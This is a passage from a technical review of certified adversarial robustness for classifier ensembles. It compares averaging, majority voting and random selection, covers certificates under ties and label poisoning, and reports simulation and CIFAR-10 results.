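where S¹_{i−A} and S²_{i−A} contain the gradients of the two members' score differences. The proof is short. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so every gradient of the averaged difference belongs to the combined set, and Theorem 2 applies. Further members can be added one at a time.

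If every member has the same set S for all its classes, the average has that set too, and which certificate is larger depends only on the gaps. This happens when engineers smooth every member with the same noise before averaging.

Petrov and colleagues compare the ensemble's certificate Qg with the members' certificates Q1 and Q2 and define three outcomes. With L = 0.1 for every score, each is easy to produce:

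- **Uniform improvement:** Qg contains everything that either member certifies, and more. Members with scores (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) each have a radius of 1, and their equal-weight average has a radius of 2.
- **Inconclusive:** Qg contains everything that both members certify, but nothing that neither does. Members with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) have radii of 4 and 2, and the average has a radius of 3.
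- **Uniform reduction:** Qg is strictly smaller than the set that both members certify. The earlier members with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.65) are an example at equal weights.

These outcomes cover every case when the certificates are balls in the same norm, but not when they are one-sided. In the example on a line with clipping, f1 at x = 1 predicts A and is certified for changes in [−4, ∞), while f2 predicts B and is certified for (−∞, 2]. The average predicts A, and Theorem 3 certifies it for [−1, ∞). This certificate excludes a change of −2, which both members' certificates cover, but includes a change of 10, which f2's does not. The case fits none of the formal definitions, but it does fit Petrov and colleagues' informal description of a reduction, in which the ensemble's certificate misses some changes that both members' certificates cover. The average's radius is also smaller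 than either member's.

### When the gap is exactly zero

Suppose A and B tie for first place in the average and the tie-breaking rule returns A. The basic certificate is then {0}. Petrov and colleagues state in their proof of Proposition 4 that the S-certificate is also {0}. But they define polar sets only for positive r, and the natural extension to r = 0 can give a larger set.

At r = 0, a change δ belongs to the polar set if s·δ ≤ 0 for every s in S, where S now contains the gradients of B's averaged score minus A's. The polar set is a cone because it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Example 2 is a simple case, though it has only one classifier. At the input 3, both outputs equal 1. If the tie-breaking rule returns class 1, the condition is 0.2δ ≤ 0 and the certificate is (−∞, 0], which is correct because class 1 leads at every input below 3. If the rule returns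 class 2, the certificate is [0, ∞), since class 2 leads at every input above 3.

Even the tightest certificate in this theory gives a tied ensemble a radius of zero if S contains a nonzero gradient s. For any t > 0, the change δ = ts satisfies s·δ = t‖s‖² > 0, so δ lies outside the cone. Because t can be arbitrarily small, every ball around the input contains changes that the certificate does not cover.

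When S contains a single non-zero gradient, the cone covers half of every ball. A small random change then has an even chance of being covered, but an attacker can choose one from the other half. Additional gradients usually make the cone narrower. Petrov and colleagues state that it shrinks to {0} when every direction has a positive inner product with at least one gradient in S. With a uniform certificate, the set of gradient differences is symmetric, so the cone contains only changes that are perpendicular to every difference, such as a change to a pixel that no ensemble member uses.

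If S contains only the zero vector, as it does when f1 always outputs (1, 0) and f2 always outputs (0, 1), the cone is the entire input space. This is correct, because the tied prediction never changes.

If the members are constant only near x, gradients elsewhere can still reduce the global certified radius to zero. A local certificate uses only the gradients near x, so it covers the whole neighbourhood in which the members are constant.

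### What other methods of proof could add

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may be conservative because it infers the ensemble's certificate from the S-Lipschitz properties of its individual members. They mention that abstract interpretation and SMT solvers might certify more. Abstract interpretation tracks a whole region of inputs through a network at once, while SMT solvers use automated logical reasoning to check whether any input in a region changes the prediction.

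When the gap is positive, the theory can understate the ensemble's robustness, as a constructed example shows. Let w(x) be a zigzag between 0 and 0.2 with slopes of 1 and −1. Suppose A's advantage over B is 0.4 + w(x) in f1 and 0.4 − w(x) in f2. In the equal-weight average, the zigzags cancel and A leads by 0.4 at every input, so the prediction never changes. Theorem 3 certifies a radius of only 0.4 because it allows for both members' advantages falling at once, which never happens here. Applying Theorem 2 directly to the averaged scores would certify input changes of any size, but that requires analysing the members together.

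A complete verifier analyses the ensemble's networks together. Brau and colleagues define it as a program that returns a differently classified input whenever one exists within a given distance. Binary search over that distance can then find the true radius to any desired precision. The computation required grows with the number of neurons, and an average of ten networks contains the neurons of all ten.

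Designers can also look for different scores that produce the same boundary. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can be implemented by a function that Lipschitz-based methods certify tightly. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues describe a score equal to the signed distance from the boundary, which makes the certified radius equal the true radius. With such a score, an ensemble with a small positive gap might turn out to be far more robust than Theorem 3 indicates. But where the averaged scores cross at a tie, the true radius is zero, so neither a different score nor a complete verifier can help.

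## Conditions under which an averaged ensemble stays certified

An averaged ensemble avoids a tie if every member predicts the same class at the input, or if one member has enough weight and a large enough prediction gap to decide the class by itself. Otherwise, members that disagree can average to a tie, however smooth they are.

### Agreement on the top class

If every member ranks class A first at some input, then A scores higher than every other class in each member. A therefore has the highest weighted average, and the ensemble predicts A.

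If all members predict A at x and every member's certificate covers a change δ, then each member still predicts A at x + δ, and so does the ensemble, whatever the weights. The changes that all members certify therefore form a certificate for the ensemble, so the ensemble's true radius is at least the smallest true radius among its members.

This proof does not assume that the scores are continuous, and the members' certificates may come from different methods. If they come from randomized smoothing, the risks of error add up, so ten certificates that each fail with a probability of at most 0.1% are all valid with a probability of at least 99%.

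The weights may vary from input to input. One variant of Sadig and colleagues' ensemble uses the geometric median, the score vector with the smallest total distance to the members' score vectors. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the members' vectors, so using it cannot change a unanimous prediction either.

The smallest member radius is only a lower bound on the ensemble's radius. In the earlier example on a line, f1 and f2 both predict A at x = 4, with scores of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) and certified radii of 5 and 1. The argument guarantees a radius of 1 for their equal-weight average, but the average has a score gap of 0.6, which certifies a radius of 3, and its decision boundary is 4 away from x.

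Proposition 5 of Petrov and colleagues is the matching result for gaps. If all members predict A, the ensemble's gap is at least the smallest member gap. Let B be the ensemble's runner-up. In each member, A leads B by at least that member's gap, because no other class is closer to A than the member's own runner-up. The ensemble's gap is the weighted average of these leads, so it is at least the weighted average of the members' gaps, which cannot be below the smallest of them.

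The elementary argument proves that the ensemble is robust to every change that all members certify, but not that a certificate computed from the ensemble's own gap and gradients covers those changes. Proposition 6 proves this second claim for S-certificates, which use a set of possible gradients instead of a single Lipschitz constant. If two members both certify δ, then in each member δ can raise rival i's score relative to A's by at most A's lead over i. In the ensemble, the relative gain is at most the weighted average of the two leads, which is A's lead over i in the ensemble. Theorem 3 therefore certifies δ for the ensemble as well, so a uniform reduction is impossible.

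### A dominant member

Unanimity is stricter than necessary. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average an accurate network that has no robustness guarantee with a robust one. Let α be the weight on the robust member, and suppose that this member predicts A. However confident the other member is in a different class, its score for A is at most 1 below its score for any rival. A's lead in the mixture is therefore at least

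α × gap − (1 − α),

where the gap is the robust member's. This is positive whenever the gap exceeds (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the robust member predicts A with a gap above 0.25 throughout a ball, the mixture predicts A throughout that ball, even if the other member's scores change abruptly. A smaller gap may not be enough. For example, if the robust member's scores are (0.6, 0.4) and the other's are (0, 1), the mixture has scores of 0.48 and 0.52 and predicts B. As Bai and colleagues point out, the threshold cannot be lowered without further information about the other member.

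If the robust member's scores have Lipschitz constant L, the reasoning behind the basic certificate gives the mixture

certified radius = (gap − (1 − α)/α) / (2L).

A robust member with a gap of 0.8 and L = 0.1 has a certified radius of 4 alone and 2.75 in a mixture with α = 0.8. The radius can shrink by a larger fraction with randomized smoothing. Bai and colleagues prove a separate formula for that case, and with σ = 0.5 and smoothed scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.29.

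A positive radius requires α to exceed 1/(1 + gap), which is at least one half. *MixedNUTS* (2024), a later method of this kind, therefore keeps α between one half and 1. Both methods convert raw network outputs to scores between 0 and 1 before averaging. Raw outputs have no upper limit, so if they were averaged directly, an attacker might make the weaker member's output large enough to outweigh the robust member at any α below 1.

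The same argument works for a group of members. Suppose that members with a combined weight of α all predict A. By Proposition 5, the gap of their average is at least the weighted average of their gaps. If this weighted average exceeds (1 − α)/α, the remaining members cannot change the prediction. In an ensemble of ten equally weighted members, nine that agree are guaranteed to outweigh the tenth if their average gap is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Six are guaranteed to outweigh the other four only if their average gap is above 2/3.

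### How much averaging can gain

Agreement among the members prevents a uniform reduction in robustness but leaves little room for improvement when they are already robust. Theorem 4 of Petrov and colleagues covers members that agree on both the top class and the runner-up, with the same gradient bound for all classes within each member. The ensemble's certificate then contains every change that all members certify, and only changes that at least one member certifies.

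A member certifies a change if the change's greatest possible effect is at most the member's gap. The proof adds these inequalities across members, using the ensemble's weights. The ensemble's gap is exactly the weighted average of the members' gaps because the members share the same top two classes. The inequality therefore holds for the weighted average if it holds for every member, and fails if it fails for every member.

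In an example from Petrov and colleagues, one member has a gap of 1, a constant of 0.5 and a radius of 1. The other has a gap of 0.75, a constant of 0.2 and a radius of 1.875. Their equal-weight average has a gap of 0.875, a constant of 0.35 and a radius of 1.25, so the second member alone would be the better choice at this input.

But the better member may differ between inputs. Suppose two members with L = 0.1 have certified radii of 4 and 1 at one input, and 1 and 4 at another. If they agree on the top two classes, their equal-weight average has a radius of 2.5 at both inputs. At radius 2, the ensemble certifies both inputs, whereas each member certifies only one. At radius 3, each member still certifies one input, but the ensemble certifies neither.

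Theorem 4 limits which changes the ensemble certifies, but the largest ball inside its certificate can still be larger than those of its members. For example, A might lead B by 0.4 in each of two members. In the first, a horizontal change moves that lead by up to 0.2 per unit and a vertical change has no effect. In the second, the directions are reversed. Each member certifies an infinite strip with a Euclidean radius of 2. Their equal-weight average certifies every change whose horizontal and vertical parts add up to at most 4, a diamond that contains a ball of radius 2.83. Petrov and colleagues mention using ensembles this way to balance certificates between directions. Zhang and colleagues had already chosen weights partly so that the members' sensitivities would cancel. With those weights, 34% of handwritten digit images lacked a robustness certificate for the right class, compared with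 36% under plain averaging.

If the members share the same gradient bound, an ensemble can certify more than all of them only by having a larger gap. Proposition 3 limits that gap for any weights. With K classes and a best member gap of r, the ensemble's gap is at most

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

Suppose there are K = 10 classes and the best member's gap between its top two scores is r = 0.8. Each member's top two scores sum to at most 1 and differ by at most 0.8, so no score exceeds 0.9. The same holds for the ensemble's averaged scores, so the nine classes below the top one share at least 0.1. The largest of their scores is at least 0.1/9, or about 0.011, which limits the ensemble's gap to 0.889. With equal Lipschitz constants, the ensemble's certified radius therefore exceeds the best member's by at most 11%. If the best member's gap is only 0.1, the ensemble's gap can be at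 most 0.5, which is five times as large as the best member's.

Averaging nine members can give a margin of 0.889 if each gives A a score of 0.9 and a different rival the remaining 0.1. Averaging two such members, with scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), gives a margin of 0.85. If L = 0.1, this raises the radius from 4 to 4.25. Averaging doubled the radius for the less confident pair that illustrated uniform improvement.

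The 11% limit applies to radii computed from the gap and a Lipschitz constant. The radius given by the smoothing formula of Cohen and colleagues is not proportional to the gap. If the nine members above are smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5, that formula gives each a radius of 0.64 and their average a radius of 0.89, an increase of 39%. But the usual procedure would miss this gain, because it sets the runner-up's probability to one minus the leader's. The leader's probability in the average is still 0.9, so the reported radius would remain 0.64.

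Proposition 7 extends the limit to two members that predict the same class but have different constants. If the members are confident, averaging them can increase the radius only a little, especially if each is about equally sensitive to every rival class. If each member's constant is the same for every rival, the ensemble's radius exceeds the better member's by at most (1 − r)/M, where r is the smaller gap and M is one of the two constants, measured here on score differences. Petrov and colleagues use the smaller constant in the statement of the proposition, but their proof ends with the larger one. Both limits are valid, but the proof's is tighter. For gaps of 0.8 and constants of 0.2 and 0.4, the stated limit allows a gain of 1, while the proof's allows 0.5.

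Proposition 8 describes when two such members can gain from being combined. They must have different runner-up classes, every other class must score low, and each member must be more robust against the other's runner-up than the other is. Some choice of weights then gives the ensemble a larger radius than either member has. Petrov and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely without careful training, and their result supports earlier proposals to encourage diversity only among the classes below the top one.

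### The cost in accuracy

If all members predict the same class, averaging returns that class even if it is wrong. Agreement therefore protects certificates only at inputs where averaging cannot correct an error. Petrov and colleagues infer that robustness seems to conflict with accuracy.

Ensemble members disagree often enough for this to matter. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) shows that the members of a calibrated ensemble are expected to disagree with one another as often as they are wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

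If two members of a two-class ensemble are each wrong on 10% of inputs and disagree on 10%, they must both be wrong on another 5%, because exactly one of them is right wherever they disagree. Averaging can therefore at best halve the error rate. It can correct errors only on inputs where the members disagree, and there the ensemble has no protection from agreement.

But an ensemble can correct an error without a uniform reduction. If A is the right class and the members' scores are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), the equal-weight average is (0.65, 0.35), which corrects the second member's error. With L = 0.1, the ensemble's radius is 1.5, between the members' radii of 4 and 1. Agreement is sufficient but not necessary to prevent a uniform reduction, so the loss of accuracy applies to ensembles that require agreement, not to every robust ensemble.

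Comparing radii without regard to correctness also exaggerates the conflict. When members disagree on an input, at least one is wrong. If a wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero, the ensemble cannot do worse than its worst member on that input, though it can still lose the certificate of a member that was right.

Averaging networks can raise both accuracy and robustness across a test set. On CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues averaged ten networks and then smoothed the ensemble. It reached an accuracy of 69.0% and an average certified radius of 0.648, compared with 65.8% and 0.535 for a single smoothed network. This is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' observation about individual inputs, because the networks had no certificates of their own before they were combined.

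Dominance is a more selective compromise because it protects the robust member's confident predictions and leaves its other predictions open to correction. Bai and colleagues found that a robust network's average gap was 0.768 on attacked images it classified correctly, but only 0.434 on unaltered images it got wrong. The accurate network's average gap was 0.982 on unaltered images it got right. With these average gaps, if the right class is the robust network's runner-up, the mixture corrects the error whenever the robust network's weight α is below about 0.69.

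These corrections are not certified, because the theorems certify only the class that the robust member predicts. The compromise can still be worthwhile. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) adjusts α and the smoothing noise together, so designers can raise certified accuracy at a chosen radius while keeping accuracy on unaltered inputs the same.

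### Ambiguous inputs and calibration

Petrov and colleagues also suggest that fragility may sometimes be appropriate. In one of their examples, six members split between "horse" and "deer" on a small photograph, and the average is almost tied. People would probably find the photograph ambiguous too, and altering a couple of pixels might change their answer. The ensemble's fragility could therefore be a sign of better calibration.

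A simple model supports this for members that disagree. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two calibrated members make independent errors and are each 80% confident. If they predict different classes, the evidence cancels and each class has a probability of 50%, so the equal-weight average of 50% is well calibrated. If they predict the same class, that class has a probability of 94%, so the average of 80% is underconfident.

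*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that such underconfidence is a general risk. An ensemble's confidence in its prediction cannot exceed its members' average confidence in their own predictions. The paper's theory and CIFAR-100 experiments both indicate that averaging calibrated members can produce a poorly calibrated ensemble. A small gap is therefore not in itself evidence of good calibration.

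Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, prove that no classifier can be both robust and always correct at an input whose true class is uncertain. If identical photographs sometimes show a horse and sometimes a deer, either prediction will sometimes be wrong, however large its certificate.

Zhang and Sun count correctness as part of robustness, so this theorem does not make fragility unavoidable. A classifier that always returns "horse" is stable at the ambiguous photograph. A calibrated classifier can also be stable. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49% throughout a region, a classifier that gives exactly those scores there is calibrated, and its prediction is the same across the region.

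Members can also disagree because one of them is wrong. In the example on a line, suppose the true boundary is at −2, so that every input within 2 of x = 0 belongs to class A. The input x = 0 is then unambiguous, and the tie there comes entirely from f2's error.

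## Voting and random selection compared with averaging

An average can lose its certificate at a tie because arbitrarily small changes in the members' scores then decide which class is ahead. Label voting cannot fail this way, even when the members disagree, because it uses only their predicted classes, which stay the same within each member's certified region.

### When every member has a certificate

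Suppose each member predicts the same class throughout the ball of radius r around x, although different members may predict different classes. The list of predicted classes is then constant in the ball, and so is the output of any fixed rule that uses only this list. The ensemble's true radius at x is therefore at least r. This holds without continuity, a Lipschitz constant or agreement among the members, and r can be the smallest of their certified radii.

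In the earlier example on a line, the two members disagree at x = 0, each with a radius of 3, and their average has a radius of zero. Under voting, each class gets one vote at every input between −3 and 3. If ties go to A, the vote returns A at all these inputs, so it has a true radius of 3 at x = 0.

The tie-breaking rule must not depend on the scores. If ties went to the more confident member, the ensemble would switch classes at x = 0, because f1 is more confident just above that point and f2 just below it. The ensemble's radius there would again be zero. Weighting each vote by the member's confidence has the same effect. The proof does not cover cascades either, because their answers also depend on which members have certificates, and this can change inside the ball.

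Label voting is the same as averaging after replacing each member's scores with 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the others. These new scores are constant near any input where the member has a certificate. This is the exception described earlier, where a tie is harmless.

A vote still has a decision boundary, but only where some member's prediction changes. Suppose we add a third member to the example, with the same slope and a boundary at 1. Each member predicts A to the right of its boundary, so the majority prediction changes at the median of the three boundaries −3, 1 and 3, which is 1. The equal-weight average changes its prediction at their mean, about 0.33, where every member has a radius of at least 0.67.

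Random selection keeps the probability of each class constant inside the ball, because no member's answer changes there. In the two-member example, if both members are equally likely to be selected, A and B each have probability 1/2 everywhere between −3 and 3. Two queries at x = 0 may still return different classes.

This guarantee requires the draw to be independent of the input, which Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) call crucial in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. If the pixel values determined which member was chosen, a tiny change to an image could select a different member and change the answer.

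### When some members lack a certificate

At a given radius, usually only some members have certificates. Mangal and colleagues give a sound rule for this case. Let the members' voting weights sum to 1, and let A be the class with the most votes. The rule certifies A at radius ε if, for every rival class,

certified weight for A > all uncertified weight + certified weight for the rival.

The uncertified weight includes uncertified votes for A. The rule is sound because A still wins at any input within distance ε of x. Every member with a certificate for A still votes for A there, so A has at least the weight on the left. A rival can get votes only from members with a certificate for that rival and members without a certificate, so it has at most the weight on the right.

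Suppose five members have equal weights. Three have certificates for A, one has a certificate for B and one has none. The rule compares 0.6 with 0.2 + 0.2 and certifies A. If one of A's three supporters loses its certificate, the comparison becomes 0.4 against 0.6, and the rule no longer certifies A. A class does not always need a majority. If seven members all have certificates and split three, two and two, the rule certifies the class with three votes.

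Because the inequality is strict, the rule never certifies a tied vote. For f1 and f2 at x = 0, it compares 0.5 with 0.5 and issues no certificate, although the vote's true radius is 3. Since ties go to the class with the lowest index, the rule could safely accept equality whenever A comes before the rival. With this change, no sound rule that uses only the members' classes and certificates could certify more, because all the uncertified members might switch to the same rival at the same nearby input.

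This worst case can be far too pessimistic for real members, since a single change would have to make all of them err at once. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, studied a simpler rule that requires more than half of the members to be individually robust, and called it "almost useless" for large ensembles. They trained each member to resist only some confusions between handwritten digits. One of these members was certifiably robust against every confusion on only 21% of test images, compared with 73% for a network trained to resist them all.

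Jonas and Evans also consider a unanimity rule, which returns a class only if every member predicts it and otherwise rejects the input. If rejections do not count as errors, one correct member with a certificate is enough to protect the ensemble, because no change within that member's radius can make all the members agree on a wrong class. A certificate for the average of the same members is also enough, because the average predicts any class that all the members predict. However, the ensemble may often give no answer. In the two-member example on a line, it would reject every input between −3 and 3.

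Mangal and colleagues use a hypothetical set of 100 inputs to show how much ordinary voting could gain. Each of three equally weighted members correctly classifies and certifies 50 inputs:

- the first member certifies inputs 1 to 50;
- the second certifies inputs 26 to 75;
- the third certifies inputs 1 to 25 and 51 to 75.

Two members therefore certify the right class on each of the first 75 inputs. Their combined weight of 2/3 exceeds the remaining 1/3, so the vote has a certified accuracy of 75%.

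This is the best possible result for three such members, because they have 150 correct certificates between them and the vote needs two per input. If the certificates overlap differently, the vote can do worse than each member. For example, if all three certify the same 25 inputs and only one member certifies each of the other 75, the vote's certified accuracy falls to 25%.

Mangal and colleagues found no gain from voting among trained networks. They tested existing ensembles in which each later network had trained only on inputs the earlier ones could not certify, so the networks' certificates rarely overlapped. In one ensemble of six digit classifiers, the best member had a certified accuracy of 95.54%, but an equally weighted vote had 0.01%. When an algorithm learned the voting weights, it usually gave almost all the weight to one member, so the vote was nearly a copy of that member.

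Mangal and colleagues then trained sets of three networks on all the data, varying only the randomness in training. In all eight settings, the equal vote's certified accuracy was 0.05 to 9 percentage points lower than the best member's. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 46% to 37%, even though ordinary accuracy rose from 54% to 57%. They attribute the lack of improvement to too little diversity among the networks. Voting prevents a zero certificate where every member has a positive one, but it can still certify fewer inputs than a single good member.

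### Finding the vote's radius

The rule of Mangal and colleagues tests one radius at a time. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) directly calculate a radius for a vote between two classes. Each voting member is a group of decision stumps, which are rules that compare one feature of the input with a threshold.

The method sorts the members that predict the winning class by certified radius, from largest to smallest, and adds up their weights until the sum exceeds half the total weight. The radius of the last member added is the vote's certified radius. Within that distance, the added members keep their predictions and together hold more than half the weight, so the other class cannot win.

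For example, if three equally weighted members all predict A with radii of 4, 2 and 1, the vote has a certified radius of 2. Requiring every member to keep its prediction would give a radius of only 1. Sorting the radii therefore prevents one fragile member from determining the ensemble's radius.

For the earlier members with scores (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6), the vote has a radius of 1 and the equal-weight average has a radius of 0.67.

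Sorting is also valid with more than two classes, but it cannot certify a winner that has only a plurality. We can instead apply the rule of Mangal and colleagues at increasing radii until it fails. Members only lose certificates as the radius grows, so once the rule fails, it also fails at every larger radius. We can also apply randomized smoothing to the vote itself, as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) does.

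### Failure rates over many inputs

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) measure how often an ensemble fails across a whole distribution of inputs, which a guarantee at one input does not show. Their measure is the adversarial risk, called the failure rate here. For a deterministic classifier, it is the share of inputs on which some allowed change, including no change, produces a wrong answer. For random selection, it is how often the attacker's best single change fools the member drawn.

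Their Theorem 3 shows that random selection never has a higher failure rate than its worst member. The attacker must choose one change to use against every draw, and against any one member this change can do no better than the best change for that member alone. The ensemble's failure rate is therefore at most the weighted average of the members' failure rates, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

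The theorem also limits how much random selection can help. The ensemble's failure rate cannot be below the smallest number obtained by dividing the lowest member failure rate by 1, the second lowest by 2, and so on. For members with failure rates of 30%, 40% and 90%, the results are 30%, 20% and 30%, so no choice of selection probabilities can bring the ensemble's failure rate below 20%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag find that random selection between two members beats both exactly when the share of inputs where an attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same change, exceeds the difference between the members' failure rates. Otherwise, using the better member alone is at least as good as any random draw. If the failure rates are 30% and 40% and the share is 20%, choosing each member half the time gives a failure rate of 25%. It is hard to make the share much larger than the difference,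 because changes that fool one network often fool others.

Early measurements overstated the robustness of random selection. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the standard attack combined the members' gradients into one direction, which might fool no member even when a separate attack on each would succeed.

Averaging has no guarantee like the one in Theorem 3. In a counterexample from the 2023 paper, the points (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) both belong to class 1. One linear classifier predicts class 1 when the sum of the coordinates is at least zero, and the other when the first coordinate minus the second is at least zero. Each classifies only one point correctly. Averaging their scores cancels the second coordinate, so the ensemble predicts class 1 only when the first coordinate is at least zero and misclassifies both points. If the points are equally common and the allowed changes are small,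 each member fails half the time and the ensemble always fails.

Dbouk and Shanbhag caution that this does not make averaging inherently more vulnerable. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they compared averaging four networks with selecting one of four at random, using a training method designed for each rule. Under attack, the two ensembles had accuracies of 52.15% and 52.13%, compared with 48.7% for a single network. Random selection needed a quarter as much computation as averaging.

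Averaging, random selection and voting can have very different error rates even with the same members. Suppose there are two classes and three members, each wrong on a different third of the inputs. A member gives the right and wrong classes scores of (0.6, 0.4) when it is right and (0, 1) when it is wrong, and no allowed change to the input affects these scores. At every input, two members are right and one is wrong, so the equal-weight average is (0.4, 0.6). Averaging therefore always predicts the wrong class, and no allowed change alters that prediction. Choosing a member uniformly at random gives the wrong class a third of the time, and voting always gives the right one.

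Averaging cannot do worse than this. It preserves a unanimous choice, so any change that makes the average wrong must also make at least one member wrong. The average can therefore fail only on inputs where at least one member can fail, so its failure rate is at most the sum of the members' failure rates. In the example, this sum is three times one third, or 100%. For ten members that each fail on 0.1% of inputs, the average fails on at most 1%.

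A similar argument limits the failure rate of voting. If the vote is wrong at a changed input, members with at least half the weight must also be wrong there. Random selection with those weights would fail at that input at least half the time. The vote's failure rate is therefore at most twice that of random selection, and so at most twice the weighted average of the members' failure rates.

Voting can still be worse than every member. Suppose each of three members is right on a different third of the inputs and wrong on the rest. Two members are then wrong on every input, so the majority vote is always wrong. If the members score (1, 0) when right and (0.4, 0.6) when wrong, their equal-weight average is (0.6, 0.4), which is always right. Averaging does better here because it uses the members' confidence, which is higher when they are right.

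| Rule, with equal weights | Upper limit on the failure rate | Each member wrong on a different third, and more confident when wrong | Each member right on a different third, and more confident when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Sum of the members' rates | 100% | 0% |
| Random selection | Average of the members' rates | 33% | 67% |
| Voting | Twice the average of the members' rates | 0% | 100% |

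### Majority votes under label poisoning

Majority voting can also protect against an attacker who corrupts the training data instead of the input. In label poisoning, the attacker changes some of the training labels. One defence, partition aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one member on each part and takes a majority vote. Changing one label then affects only one member.

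The usual certificate assumes that one changed label can switch a member's vote to any class. Each change can then reduce the winner's lead over a rival by two votes, so the outcome is safe if the number of changes is at most half the lead. If ten members split seven to three and ties go to the original winner, the outcome is safe against two changed labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with guarantees for the individual members. For each member and each class, the method calculates how many labels an attacker must change to make the member predict that class. It then finds the fewest label changes, totaled across members, that let another class win the vote. The certificate is one less than this number.

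We can find the smallest change that lets each rival class overtake the original winner, then take the smallest of these, because checking every combination would take too long. If a third class finishes ahead of both, it has also overtaken the winner, so the calculation for that class already covers the case. This makes the search a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly in this case.

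Suppose three members all predict A, and making them predict B takes 5, 8 and 20 changed labels. B needs two votes, so the attacker must change at least 5 + 8 = 13 labels, and the vote can withstand 12. The usual certificate would guarantee only one. The label counts add because the attacker has to corrupt each member's training data separately. A change to the input reaches every member at once, so if 5, 8 and 20 were certified radii instead, the vote's radius would be the second smallest, 8.

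Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate exactly how many training labels an attacker must change to flip each member's prediction. They can do this because they use idealized, infinitely wide networks, whose predictions have a simple mathematical form. In one two-class version, each training label raises or lowers the score by an amount that depends on how similar its example is to the test input. The attack that needs the fewest changes therefore targets the labels that contribute most to the current prediction.

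Adding members can weaken the guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a vote of 10 members could withstand a median of 219 changed labels on correctly classified images, while a vote of 1,000 members could withstand 173. On handwritten digits, 12 members could withstand 356 changes and 1,200 members only 82. With very many members, a single changed label could often change a member's vote, so the new certificate was no better than the usual one.

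A single network trained on all the data sometimes did even better. In a test of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the single network's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at a number of changed labels for which the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

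## How often it happens in simulations and trained image classifiers

Proposition 4 shows that some choice of weights produces a tie whenever two members disagree. With fixed weights, how often an ensemble nearly ties depends on how often its members disagree and how evenly matched they are when they do. Petrov and colleagues studied this in 2023, first with random scores and then with trained image classifiers.

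Both investigations compare prediction gaps. When all members share the same gradient bound, a larger gap gives a larger certificate, so a uniform reduction occurs exactly when the ensemble's gap is smaller than every member's.

### Random scores

Petrov and colleagues simulated 1,000 ensembles of two, three or four members, drawing each member's scores uniformly from all the ways of dividing a total of 1 among four classes. With equal weights, 43.2% of the ensembles had a smaller gap than their worst member, and only a few had a larger gap than their best member.

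The rate is high mostly because random members often disagree. Two independent members pick the same one of four classes a quarter of the time, three do so one time in 16, and four one time in 64. If the three ensemble sizes were equally common, the members would be unanimous in 11% of ensembles. Each of the other 89% would tie exactly under some choice of weights, and equal weights left nearly half of them less robust than their worst member.

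In the simplest case, the rate of uniform reduction can be calculated exactly, without a network. Suppose there are two members and two classes, and each member's gap is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The members disagree half the time. When they do, the average has a smaller gap than either member unless one member's gap is at least three times the other's, which happens a third of the time. The rate is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third.

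Trained networks are not independent in this way, because they learn from the same labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained sets of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. The networks disagreed little on test images when trained with the true labels. When trained with random labels, they grew more confident on test images while disagreeing more, and each network's prediction for a given image was effectively a random draw. The simulation resembles the random-label experiment, in which the networks had nothing general to learn.

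Disagreement still occurs with real labels. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement between repeated training runs of ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Disagreement was more common on images the networks misclassified but also occurred on images they got right.

Random members are also much less confident than robust ones. With four classes, a random member's gap averages 0.25. One of the trained CIFAR-10 networks described next has an average gap of 0.76, and only 1.4% of random draws exceed that. So the 43.2% figure is weak evidence about ensembles whose members have large certificates.

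### Trained networks

For the second investigation, Petrov and colleagues used networks that Horváth and colleagues had trained and released. Three ensembles each contained six small 20-layer networks (ResNet20s) trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A fourth contained three 50-layer networks (ResNet50s) trained on ImageNet with σ = 1. The networks in an ensemble differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made during training.

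Petrov and colleagues smoothed each network with the same amount of noise it had been trained on, then averaged the smoothed scores with equal weights. Horváth and colleagues did these steps in the reverse order. Smoothing first gives each network its own certificate. Petrov and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images.

| Ensemble | Uniform reduction | Uniform improvement | Average gap: worst member | Average gap: one fixed member | Average gap: ensemble | Average gap: best member |
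|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 3.9% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
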